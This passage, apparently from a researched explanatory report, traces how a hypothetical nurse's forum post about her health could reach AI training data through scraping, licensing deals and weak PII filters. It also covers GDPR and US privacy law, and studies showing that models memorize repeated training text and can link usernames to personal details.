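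The software highlighted 851 passages, and participants accepted 495 of them (58%) as risky disclosures. They left 357 of those 495 (72%) unchanged, altered 114 and were undecided about the rest. Including a few they had not accepted, they altered 127 of the 851 highlighted passages (15%).

Participants mostly kept what their posts needed. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accepted passages they kept 3.7 for importance and 2.2 for risk on average, and those they altered 2.6 for importance and 3.6 for risk. One participant was comfortable with a disclosure because "it adds value to my post", and did not believe it was identifying.

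Participants most often rejected a highlight because they did not mind sharing the information, the reason given for 152 passages. They rejected another 115 because the highlight made no sense, such as a highlighted "the" or "him", and 28 because the software had missed the context. For example, hiding the city serves little purpose when reporting a stolen car in r/Tacoma, and one participant had to give her pet's name and age to post in a subreddit for people mourning their pets.

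Some of these judgements were doubtful. One participant rejected a highlight on a 15th wedding anniversary because "lots of people have been married for 15 years". Krsek and colleagues point out that people who married exactly 15 years ago are a far smaller group than Reddit users as a whole, and that other details in a post can narrow the group further.

One version of the software only highlighted passages, and the other also named the category, such as "health". Participants accepted 46% of the plain highlights and 65% of the labelled ones. One participant had never thought of gender as identifying information. But the labels made little difference to how often people altered the highlighted text. They altered 12.5% of plain highlights and 16.4% of labelled ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Practice may also explain some of the rise in acceptance, since the plain version always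 came first.

The numbers are weaker evidence than the total of 851 passages implies. Participants reviewed the same posts with both versions, so many disclosures were counted twice, and all the ratings come from 21 people who had volunteered to discuss their posts with researchers. The highlights also did not explain who might use a disclosure or how, and 16 participants wanted more explanation of this kind. Participants also wanted help with rewording, so they may have left some passages alone because they could not see how to make them safer. This is plausible because most participants in Wang and colleagues' study failed at the same task even after learning exactly what to hide.

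### Ignorance or a fair trade?

Bernstein and colleagues note that early studies of social networks found no relationship between how much people worried about privacy and how much they disclosed. Researchers call this gap between concern and behaviour the "privacy paradox", and one explanation is that people don't understand what they are giving away. However, the gap may not exist. In *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, Dienlin and Sun (2021) criticise a 2020 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues of how concern and perceived risk relate to disclosure.

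The main alternative to ignorance as an explanation is the "privacy calculus", a model in which people disclose something when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. Someone can worry about privacy and still post because they need help more. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes the privacy calculus as one of the most popular explanations of disclosure, though the model has also attracted criticism.

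Many people do weigh the risks of posting. *The Post that Wasn't* (Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues, 2013) studied 18 Facebook users who sometimes decided not to share something. Some of Krsek and colleagues' participants had changed their age or gender in posts, and they were more willing to alter passages that they considered risky and unimportant.

But this weighing is unstable. *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010) found order effects: people valued the privacy of the same data very differently depending on the order in which the experiment presented the options. It also found endowment effects, which generally means that people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brandimarte and colleagues' students disclosed less when the chance of exposure was lower. If a person's valuation changes this easily, a post shows what they were willing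 to share at that moment and in that setting, but it is weak evidence of a considered view about every later use.

The calculus also depends on how risky the person thinks a post is. Krsek and colleagues' participants kept the passages they rated as low-risk, but nobody tested those ratings by trying to identify the participants from their posts. Wang and colleagues' participants were poor at estimating what a model could infer. Together, the studies suggest that many people weigh benefits and risks sensibly but estimate the risks badly. Better information might lead them to change a few details, such as an exact date or a workplace, but not to stop posting.

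### How people react when they see the inferences

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gave 18 regular ChatGPT users some of this missing information by showing them what a model could infer from their chat histories. Participants rated 215 inferences and chose about half of them themselves. The tool selected the rest, which it had scored as the most sensitive.

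Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. This supports the privacy calculus, since most of what a model inferred did not bother people once they saw it. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman said, "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI," after seeing an inference about how she had persevered under strain, which was based on her chats about caregiving and coursework.

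Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they also found them surprising, with an average comfort of 1.7 for the 23 surprising ones and 3.2 for the 12 others. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised concerns about how the system could have known something. They had written the messages themselves but hadn't expected a model to draw those conclusions, a kind of misjudgement that the privacy calculus tends to leave out. Some of the discomfort came from inaccurate inferences. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person.

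Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider would use it to improve future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. Participants said they had chosen to deal with the provider and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with the others. The 18 participants knew AI well and were rating inferences from private chats, so the averages may not apply to social media posts. Their reasoning is more likely to apply, since the nurse had no arrangement with an AI developer either.

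## How do posts get into training data, and who is told?

An AI developer can train on the nurse's post without any arrangement with her. It can get the text from a web archive, the forum's owner or another page that quotes her. Several organisations may handle the post before a model learns from it, and most of them have no way to contact her.

### From the forum to the model

Once the post is on a public page, it can be copied by crawlers, which are programs that follow links across the web and download what they find. According to Privacy International's August 2024 explainer *Large language models and data protection*, AI developers use text they have collected themselves as well as public collections such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of much of the web. Reddit posts have also circulated in bulk archives, such as the one Dou and colleagues sampled.

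Platforms can also supply posts directly. BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts* quotes the announcement of a 2024 deal that gives Google's software direct access to new public posts and comments, partly for training models. Unlike a crawler's snapshot, this kind of feed continues to supply new posts. A platform that builds its own models already has the posts on its servers.

Whoever compiles the corpus then turns web pages into training text. Software strips out menus and adverts, identifies the language, and discards pages that look like spam, pornography or gibberish. The nurse's post would probably pass these filters, because it is ordinary English and they aren't designed to remove private text.

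The next step removes duplicates but keeps one copy of each text. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method splits each text into overlapping runs of, for example, five words, then divides the number of runs two texts share by the number of different runs across both. The nurse's post has 16 words and therefore 12 runs. If someone quotes it in full on another site and adds 24 words of advice, the new text has 40 words and 36 runs, including all 12 of hers, so the similarity is 12/36, or about 0.33. Software that removes only texts with a similarity above 0.8 would keep both.

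Training is the last step. By then, people outside the company can rarely tell whether a particular post is still in the training data, because OpenAI, Google and Meta reveal little about what they train on, as Privacy International notes.

### What the filters leave in

Many developers also run a filter for personal information, and the simplest kind looks for text in a fixed format. An email address has an @ sign in the middle and an ending such as ".com". An IP address, which identifies a device on a network, usually has four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by full stops. Phone numbers are harder to detect because order numbers can look the same. The filter misses a description such as "night-shift nurse in Leeds" because it has no fixed format.

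More advanced tools also try to recognise names of people and places. One might mark "Leeds", but deleting every place name would make the corpus much less useful, and "night-shift nurse" is not a name. Even a perfect filter for names and contact details would have left almost all the disclosures in Dou and colleagues' Reddit corpus untouched.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions, built from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Developers use it for image models, not chatbots, but its text comes from Common Crawl, which language model developers also use.

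In April 2025, the team downloaded 12.8 million random samples, or 0.1% of the total. They used software to read text inside the images, then ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting PII, on that text and on the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and email addresses in 16,000. Many flags were wrong because the tool sometimes mistook random digits for an identity or account number. The researchers therefore checked samples by hand before counting them in their findings.

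They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. In 142 samples, a full name appeared with the person's race, religion or sexual orientation, though some of these people were celebrities. They counted CVs and cover letters most carefully. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, and 3,634 of them could still be downloaded. After removing illegible and fake documents, the team had 805. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news article that matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year. Scaling this up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, because the team searched with English keywords and couldn't confirm people who had no public profile.

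Of the 168 documents, 112 gave a physical address. Others disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Most of those the team could date were online before 2022. The applicants had disclosed this information to get a job, much as the nurse disclosed hers to get support.

CommonPool's creators had tried to protect people's privacy, mainly by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring missed at least 100 million images of faces, and it didn't remove names from captions. Their audit can't give a rate for social media posts, because it covers one image dataset and was designed to find minimum figures. It does show that a widely used dataset can contain a great deal of personal information even after its creators try to protect privacy. Users had downloaded DataComp's datasets about 2.2 million times, but nobody knows how many commercial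 models were trained on them because companies rarely disclose their training data.

### When deleting stops helping

If the nurse deletes her post before anyone copies it, the deletion works. After that, it depends on who has a copy.

Deleting a post most easily affects the copies held by licensed companies. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reported that Reddit bars its licensees from using deleted posts. According to Saltman, in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI*, Reddit says it notifies licensees of deletions in real time and can cut off a company that ignores the deletions. Saltman's article appears on the website of Redact, which sells software for deleting posts and so has a reason to stress what deletion can do. Even so, Saltman accepts that deletion does nothing to a model that has already trained on the post. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s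 Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* questions whether anyone can separate a deleted post from training data.

Deleting a post leaves copies in archives and on other sites. Hong and colleagues traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. The image in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. Replies that quote the nurse would also remain.

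CommonPool is unusual because it distributes links to images, not the images themselves, so deleting an image from a website can keep it from people who use the dataset later. All the links worked when its creators built it in 2023, but 21.4% of those the team tried in 2025 failed. Of these failures, 35% were dead links and 19% were websites refusing access. But the captions were still in the dataset, and anyone who had downloaded the images earlier could have kept them. A text corpus normally contains the words themselves, so deleting a post would not keep it from later users of the corpus.

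Websites that change their minds about crawling have a similar problem. A site can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl complies, but the request has no legal force. Many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, after CommonPool's last snapshot.

Once training has finished, none of these deletions reaches the model, and changing the model itself is a separate and much harder task.

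### What the platforms' terms allow

Reddit's terms are the broadest. The User Agreement that took effect on 1 July 2026, which Saltman quotes, gives the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence that includes "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models". Reddit can pass this licence on to others, and it signed deals with Google in early 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and with OpenAI that May. The deals exclude private messages and private communities, but users can't opt their public posts out.

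Saltman estimates that Reddit earned about $140 million from licensing in 2025, or roughly three cents for each post or comment written that year. In its 2025 accounts, the company reported another $143.7 million still to be earned, mainly from long-term licensing contracts. Investors had hoped for more, and its shares fell 21% after it announced no new licensing deals with its second-quarter 2026 results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

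The contracts offer some protection. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* lists what licensees may not do with posts, such as identify people or run background checks. These rules bind the companies that sign, but not a stranger who later types the nurse's username into a chatbot.

Reddit is also trying to stop companies from taking posts without paying. It sued Anthropic in June 2025, then the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms that October. A year later, it said it would move towards requiring people to log in to read the site. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the "vast majority" of unauthorised access came through logged-out browsing. Reddit will test the change outside the US first. The change could affect many readers, since about 59% of daily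 users were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to Oberoi's *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (2026). A login wall would make the nurse's future posts harder to scrape, but Reddit could still license them.

Meta, X and LinkedIn use posts mainly to train their own models. Meta began training on the public posts and comments of adults in the EU on 27 May 2025, after telling them through its apps and by email. It had announced a similar plan for the UK in September 2024. Meta gave EU and UK users a form for objecting, but gave US users no equivalent.

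xAI, which bought X in 2025, trains its chatbot Grok partly on X posts. X's privacy policy permits this, and users who don't want it must find a setting and switch it off. Like Reddit, X restricts others' use of posts while using them itself. In June 2025, it banned outside developers from using posts obtained through its data interface to train large models.

On 3 November 2025, LinkedIn extended its AI training to data from members in the EU, the UK and several other places, with the setting on by default. A year earlier, US members had found the setting already on before the company updated its privacy policy.

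| Platform and date of terms | Posts used | Whose models | Main form of notice | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, July 2026 | Public posts and comments | Google's, OpenAI's and other licensees' | User Agreement and privacy policy | None except deletion |
| Meta in the EU, May 2025 | Adults' public posts and comments | Meta's | App notices and emails | Objection form |
| X, November 2024 | Public posts | xAI's and some partners' | Privacy policy | Setting, on by default |
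| LinkedIn, November 2025 | Profile details and public posts | LinkedIn's and its affiliates' | Notice of new terms | Setting, on by default |

All four sets of terms apply to posts made before the company announced the training. Opting out can only keep these older posts out of later training.

Defaults like these are common. Davison (2026) reports in *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training* that Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, found that eight of the ten most popular social media platforms train on users' content unless the users object. Davison also describes Muse Image, a tool that let people generate pictures based on other people's public Instagram accounts. Meta had included every public account automatically, and paused the feature in July 2026 after complaints. This use is closer to retrieval than to training, because the tool drew on a chosen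 account when someone asked for a picture. A person who had objected only to training might not have expected it.

### The duty to tell people

European law requires companies to tell people when they process their personal data. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a company that collects data directly from people, such as a platform that trains on its own users' posts, must inform them at the time. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a web crawl. The developer must then tell people, normally within a month, who it is, what data it has, where the data came from, why it wants the data and what rights they have.

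Article 14 doesn't require a company to tell people what they already know, and it makes exceptions where a law requires the company to obtain the data or where the company has a duty of professional secrecy. The most important exception for AI training applies when informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer with billions of web pages can argue that it has no contact details for most of the people described in them, and that finding the nurse behind a username would invade her privacy. The law still requires the developer to protect people's interests in other ways, including by publishing the information it would otherwise have given them.

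In practice, that can mean a page on the developer's website. The nurse would have to suspect that a particular company had her post, find the page and work out whether it applied to her. The opt-out tool for CommonPool had the same problem. It let people search the dataset and ask for their data to be removed, but, as Hong and colleagues point out, they first had to know their information was there.

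### Training without consent

Telling people about training is different from asking their permission. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. AI developers usually rely on another, "legitimate interest". For this basis to apply, the company must have a legitimate purpose, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

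Developers can easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to apply to the nurse, because no model needs her post in particular, but a model needs a very large number of posts and pages like it. The third depends partly on what she could reasonably have expected. Privacy International argues that indiscriminate scraping fails the test, not least because nobody would have expected this kind of training before 2022. That argument is weaker for posts written after a platform has clearly notified its users. But most people who learn of training from a notice already have years of older posts on the same account.

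Health data has extra protection. A company generally can't use it without explicit consent or another special justification, such as the person having "manifestly made public" the data. A developer could try to rely on this justification if the nurse posted her own diagnosis, but not if she posted her mother's, because her mother didn't make it public.

Regulators and courts have examined the legitimate interest argument mainly in Meta's case. In June 2024, Meta postponed its training on European posts at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. The Irish regulator then asked the board of European data protection authorities for an opinion. The board answered in December that legitimate interest could justify training in some cases, if the company passed the three-part test. Meta made its notices clearer, simplified its objection form and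 added filters. In May 2025, the Irish regulator let the training go ahead but asked Meta for a report on how well these measures worked.

A German consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, went to court to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an urgent injunction. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that milder means wouldn't achieve it as effectively, and that Meta's interests outweighed those of its users. The court gave weight to Meta's use of only public posts, which search engines could also find, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The ruling was preliminary and concerned one company with direct access to its users. A developer that scrapes the same posts from the web can't send those users a notice or an objection form, so it would have a weaker case by this reasoning.

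### The proposed change to EU law

The EU may soon write this legal basis into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that it presented as a way to cut costs for business. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The part on the AI Act is already law, but the part on personal data is not.

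The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on that part on 21 October 2026. A new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) by KIberblick, a German site about AI. KIberblick adds that companies often rely on this basis already, but that its legality has been disputed. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council also decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

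The European Parliament expects to settle its own position on the change in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement. The change would not apply directly to the nurse, because the UK has its own version of the GDPR.

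Companies and their supporters argue that asking so many people for consent is unworkable, and that the posts are already public. Meta has also argued that a model trained without European posts would understand European dialects, humour and local knowledge less well. This argument has some force, since a model that had never seen British forum posts might not know what "27F" or "my mum" suggests about a writer. But while it supports training on many people's posts, it doesn't justify making each of them object instead of asking them first.

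Privacy groups think the proposal favors the largest companies. noyb argues that the big American platforms would gain most, because few European companies have as much data or money. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the proposal "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb also objects that the rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and social media posts they wrote decades ago.

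The two sources also read Article 88bis differently. noyb expects companies' interests to be automatically presumed to prevail, and says the safeguards the Council added only repeat existing duties. KIberblick describes a rule that still refers to the GDPR's ordinary provision on legitimate interest. If that reference keeps the three-part test in force, a company would still have to weigh its interests against the nurse's, and she could still argue that a post about a diagnosis deserves more protection than a restaurant review. If the new article replaces the weighing, she would be left mainly with the right to object, which is of little use if she doesn't know a company has her post.

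### How the United States differs

A nurse in California would have fewer rights over the same post. California's privacy law gives residents the right to know what data a business has about them and to have it deleted, but it exempts "publicly available" information. This exemption originally applied to government records, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 extended it to information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. Hong and colleagues conclude that the exemption could cover much of what people post on public forums, even when the subject is sensitive. The exemption doesn't cover posts restricted to a specific audience, so a post in a closed support group would have more protection than one in an open forum.

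The law also applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than $25 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. A university or nonprofit that compiles a dataset may therefore not be covered, though a large company that trains on the dataset would be. Oregon's law, in force since July 2024, covers many nonprofits but has a similar exemption for public information.

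The GDPR has no general exemption of this kind. Hong and colleagues want American lawmakers to narrow theirs, partly because they think indiscriminate scraping is incompatible with contextual integrity. For now, some of the main American disputes over training on posts are between companies. If Reddit wins its cases against Anthropic and Perplexity, it will have more control over who can use its members' posts, but neither company will have to ask those members.

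## How does a model come to store what a post said?

Whether a model stores the nurse's post depends mostly on how many copies the corpus contains, but the size of the model, the size of the corpus and when the copies appear in training also matter.

### How repetition raises a probability

Training reduces a number called the loss. For one text, the loss is the sum (Σ) of the errors on all its tokens, each measured as before by the negative natural logarithm (ln) of the probability (p) of the right token:

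loss = −Σ ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a lower loss on the post means the model is more likely to write exactly that post.

Suppose a model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.1% after the prefix "27F, night-shift nurse in" before it has trained on the post. Suppose also that each copy of the post doubles the odds of "Leeds" against all other words. Between copies, the model trains on other texts, many of which put nurses in London or Manchester, and these lower the odds. The last two columns of the table assume that these texts cut the odds by a third each time, so the odds grow by a factor of only 4/3 per copy. All the figures are made up.

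| Copies seen | Probability of "Leeds" | Loss on "Leeds" | Probability with forgetting | Loss with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 6.2 | 0.13% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 4.2 | 0.3% | 5.8 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.0% | 4.6 |
| 16 | 98.5% | 0.02 | 9% | 2.4 |

One copy of the post makes almost no difference, with or without forgetting. Sixteen copies make "Leeds" nearly certain without forgetting, but it is still an unlikely guess when forgetting is included.

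This interference occurs in real models. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how the loss on memorized passages changed during the training of Pythia, a family of open models. They found that training on other texts counteracted the learning of duplicated passages and caused forgetting, which explains why those passages needed so many copies.

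To reproduce the whole post, the model has to get all twelve words after the prefix right, not just "Leeds". If each word were one token with a probability of 50%, the model would write all twelve correctly about once in 4,096 tries. At 99% each, it would succeed 89% of the time.

### What counts as memorized

The usual test for memorization is exact continuation. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a model the first 50 tokens of a training text and have it generate the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. The text counts as memorized only if all 50 match the original. The nurse's post is too short for this test, so a tester would have to include some of the surrounding thread.

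This test is strict. If the post said "Leeds" and the model gave "London" 45% and "Leeds" 40%, the model would write "London" every time, and the tester would record a miss. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they can produce less likely continuations. Some researchers therefore measure the probability itself. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), for example, estimates how likely a model is to generate the true ending of a passage given its beginning.

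Even a low probability can matter, because software can submit the same prompt many times. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of completing the nurse's post word for word on each try. The chance that it fails 1,000 times in a row is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one exact match is about 63%. After 3,000 tries it is about 95%. Producing the word "Leeds" alone would not show that the model had stored the post. In the example above, the word had a probability of 0.1% before any training on the post, so a model without that training would be just as likely to produce it in 1,000 tries.

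Someone without the original post must also work out which of the 1,000 answers matches it, and the model's own probabilities help. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model the beginnings of passages that appeared only once in its training data. They generated 20 endings for each and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. With the best settings, this ending exactly matched the original for 50.7% of the passages. More elaborate ranking methods added little. The passages came from a benchmark made for extraction tests, so the result doesn't mean that a model can complete half of all posts.

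A more sensitive measure, called exposure, can detect traces too faint to show in the model's answers. The tester lists possible answers, such as 64 British towns, and ranks them by the probability the model gives each one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true answer). If the true answer were Leeds, its exposure would be 6 if it ranked first of the 64 and 2 if it ranked 16th. The model may not write even a top-ranked answer, because the most likely answer on the list can still be improbable.

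Most of these measurements go back to the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues. Borkar and colleagues credit the Carlini group's 2019 paper with the term "memorization" for language models. In 2021, Carlini's group extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and introduced the term "k-eidetic memorization". A text is k-eidetically memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training documents. Memorization is more worrying when k is low. As Al Sahili and colleagues point out, it matters less if a model repeats a common phrase than if it repeats a name and phone number found in only a few documents. In 2023, Carlini's group showed that memorization increases with model size, the number of copies of the text in the training data and the length of the prefix.

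### Hubble: planting texts in the training data

The effect of repetition is hard to measure in an ordinary corpus because texts with many copies are often unusual in other ways. A software licence, for example, is both widely copied and formulaic, so a model might learn it easily for either reason. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Hubble* by planting texts in the training data and randomizing the number of copies of each.

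Their main experiment used eight models, four with 1 billion parameters (1B) and four with 8 billion (8B). At each size, two models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text and two on 500 billion. One model in each pair trained on the ordinary corpus, and the other trained on the same corpus with the planted texts, which included biographies, chats, book passages and test questions. Most planted texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used only some of these numbers. The researchers also removed existing matches to these texts from the web text, so they knew how many copies each model had trained on. The planted texts made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

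Most of the biographies described fictional people. Each gave a name followed by seven details: nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long identification number. The team also used the openings of real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights.

The simplest test of memorization compared a model's loss on a fictional biography it had trained on with its loss on one it hadn't. The table shows how often the loss was lower on the biography it had trained on. Guessing would give 50%. Both models had trained on 500 billion tokens.

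| Copies in training | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

The test was about as accurate as guessing for a biography that appeared once. But a single copy of the planted test questions still raised accuracy on three of the question sets in models trained on 100 billion tokens. So the average effect of one copy can be measurable across many texts, even when nobody can tell whether the model trained on a particular one.

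The loss test requires the tester to already have the whole biography. A stranger trying to learn more about someone would have only part of it, so Wei and colleagues also asked the models for missing details. When the prompt supplied most of the other facts, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the missing one with close to 100% accuracy with just 16 copies of the biography in its training data. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

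Recall also depended on the kind of detail. The models often gave the correct email address, even when the prompt contained little else. They could complete the identification number after the full biography, but after a name alone they wrote a generic sentence. Given only a name and nationality, they picked the right occupation from a list less than half the time, even when the biography had many copies, while their accuracy on most other details was nearly perfect. Some correct answers needed no memorization, since even models that had never trained on the biographies could often guess a nationality from a name.

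A colleague who already knows the nurse's age, job and city could therefore get a model to complete her post more easily than a stranger who knows only her username. But the colleague also has less to learn. The missing detail might be the nurse's diagnosis.

### Model size, corpus size and timing

With the same number of copies, the 8B models memorized more than the 1B models on every kind of planted text. This is partly because larger models have more storage space and partly because they need fewer repetitions to store the same text. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this with 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits each, which contain no grammar or facts for a model to use. Some strings appeared in training far more often than others.

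The models in the study stored roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold at most 8 billion bits, or 0.08 bits for each token in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so it could not store everything it trained on.

The models also became faster at memorizing as training went on. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through, the models learned the second set in fewer repetitions than the first. Parts of the network had learned to tell strings apart, and this carried over to the new ones. The largest of the simpler, one-layer models memorized some new strings after seeing them once, where memorizing meant predicting at least 90% of the digits correctly. Random digits are very different from forum posts, but the result still shows that no fixed number of copies makes a text safe from memorization.

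Models memorize repeated text less readily when the training corpus is larger. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that memorization increased more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. They call this dilution. A text planted 16 times appears about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger one, which leaves five times as much other text to undo the effect of each copy.

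Commercial corpora are larger still. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so 16 copies of a post would be nearly a trillion tokens apart on average. But many commercial models also have far more parameters than Hubble's, which makes memorization easier. The experiment can't show whether the larger corpus or the larger model would matter more at that scale.

Timing also made a large difference. The team trained additional 1B models with the planted texts confined to one part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model whose copies were spread throughout. In tests during training, memorization rose as the copies appeared, peaked after the last one, and then declined, even for texts with 256 copies.

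The age of a post doesn't determine when a model trains on it. Hubble's corpus was in random order, so a post from 2012 could appear near the end of training. A developer could choose the order, and Wei and colleagues recommend both order and dilution as safeguards, but the nurse can't control either.

### What the chats revealed

The chats in Hubble are its closest match to social media posts. Like a forum thread, they are conversational, carry a username and reveal things about the writer without listing them. They came from a dataset in which paid volunteers chatted in pairs, each playing a person described in a short text called a persona. The researchers gave one speaker in each chat a random username, such as FloodBassoon371, and planted the chats in the training data without the personas.

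In one chat, FloodBassoon371 calls dancing a "ticket to fame" and says they hate country music. The persona behind the chat is an amazing dancer who cringes at country music. To link the chat to the persona, a model would have to connect the username with what the chat says about the person, not just with its exact words.

The researchers first gave the models a username and ten personas, and checked which persona each model assigned the highest probability. The models picked the matching persona little more often than the 10% expected from guessing, although they had memorized the chats. The better a model had memorized a chat, the lower the probability it assigned to the matching persona.

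The team then reversed the test by giving the models a persona and ten usernames. The best result was 34%, more than three times chance. It came from the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, using a conversation-style prompt and chats that had 64 copies.

The difference may come from how the test compares answers. A model that has memorized a chat assigns high probability to its exact words after the username, which makes any other sentence less likely, including a true description of the writer. The ten personas also differ in wording, and some are more probable than others regardless of the user. In the reverse test, the persona is the same for all ten usernames, so its wording doesn't favor any of them and a weak link to the right one can be detected.

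The first test corresponds to a stranger who has only the nurse's username, and who would learn almost nothing from a model like these. The second corresponds to a colleague who knows her circumstances and has a list of ten suspected accounts. Even then, the model would pick the wrong account about two times in three, and it reached that accuracy only after training on 64 copies of the same conversation. Luck may also have raised the 34% a little, since it is the best of several results.

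Wei and colleagues point out that these results are a minimum, because a better prompt might recover more. The chats were also short and mostly about everyday interests. Someone who has posted for ten years under one username has given a model many more chances to link that name to a job or an illness.

### One post, many copies or a long history

If the nurse's post appears once in a very large corpus, a model will probably not store it in a form that anyone can recover. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), which tested models of about 3 billion parameters, also found that memorization required substantial repetition. However, Al Sahili and colleagues recovered many passages that appeared only once.

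A post that other people copy is at greater risk of being stored. If it spreads widely, it may appear on sites that republish Reddit threads, in news articles and in replies that quote it. Removing duplicates helps with exact copies but can miss a quotation inside a longer text, as with the reply that added 24 words of advice to the nurse's post. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that a new copy still has an effect when the training data already contains others. In an experiment with GPT-2, the data already contained eight exact copies of a passage, and the researchers tested whether they could detect a ninth. They scored 0.74 on a scale where 0 is guessing. When the eight other texts had different endings, the score for detecting one copy of the passage was only slightly higher, at 0.83.

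If a post has 16 copies and some disappear before training, the post will have less effect on the model, so asking other sites to take down their copies can be worthwhile.

People also repeat facts about themselves in different words. The nurse might write "I'm on nights again" one month and "twelve hours on the ward and the bus to Leeds was late" the next. Software that removes duplicates wouldn't match these sentences, even though both suggest the same job.

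Wei and colleagues tested something similar by replacing the copies of each fictional biography with paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 mini. When the prompt included every fact but one, the 8B model's accuracy at choosing the missing fact fell from 100% to 89%. But when the prompt included only the person's name, and the biography had many versions, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. Varying the wording seems to have strengthened the association between the name and the facts, rather than tying the facts to one fixed text.

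For someone with a long posting history, this may matter more than whether a model can recite any single post. The biographies overstate the risk in one way, because every paraphrase included the person's name and every detail. A real post usually reveals one or two details, and if the developer removed usernames, the model can't learn that several posts belong to the same person unless something in the text connects them.

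### Fine-tuning works on much less text

A company might build an assistant for a support forum by fine-tuning an existing model on the forum's old posts. The collection would be far smaller than the original training corpus, so each post would make up a much larger share of the training text.

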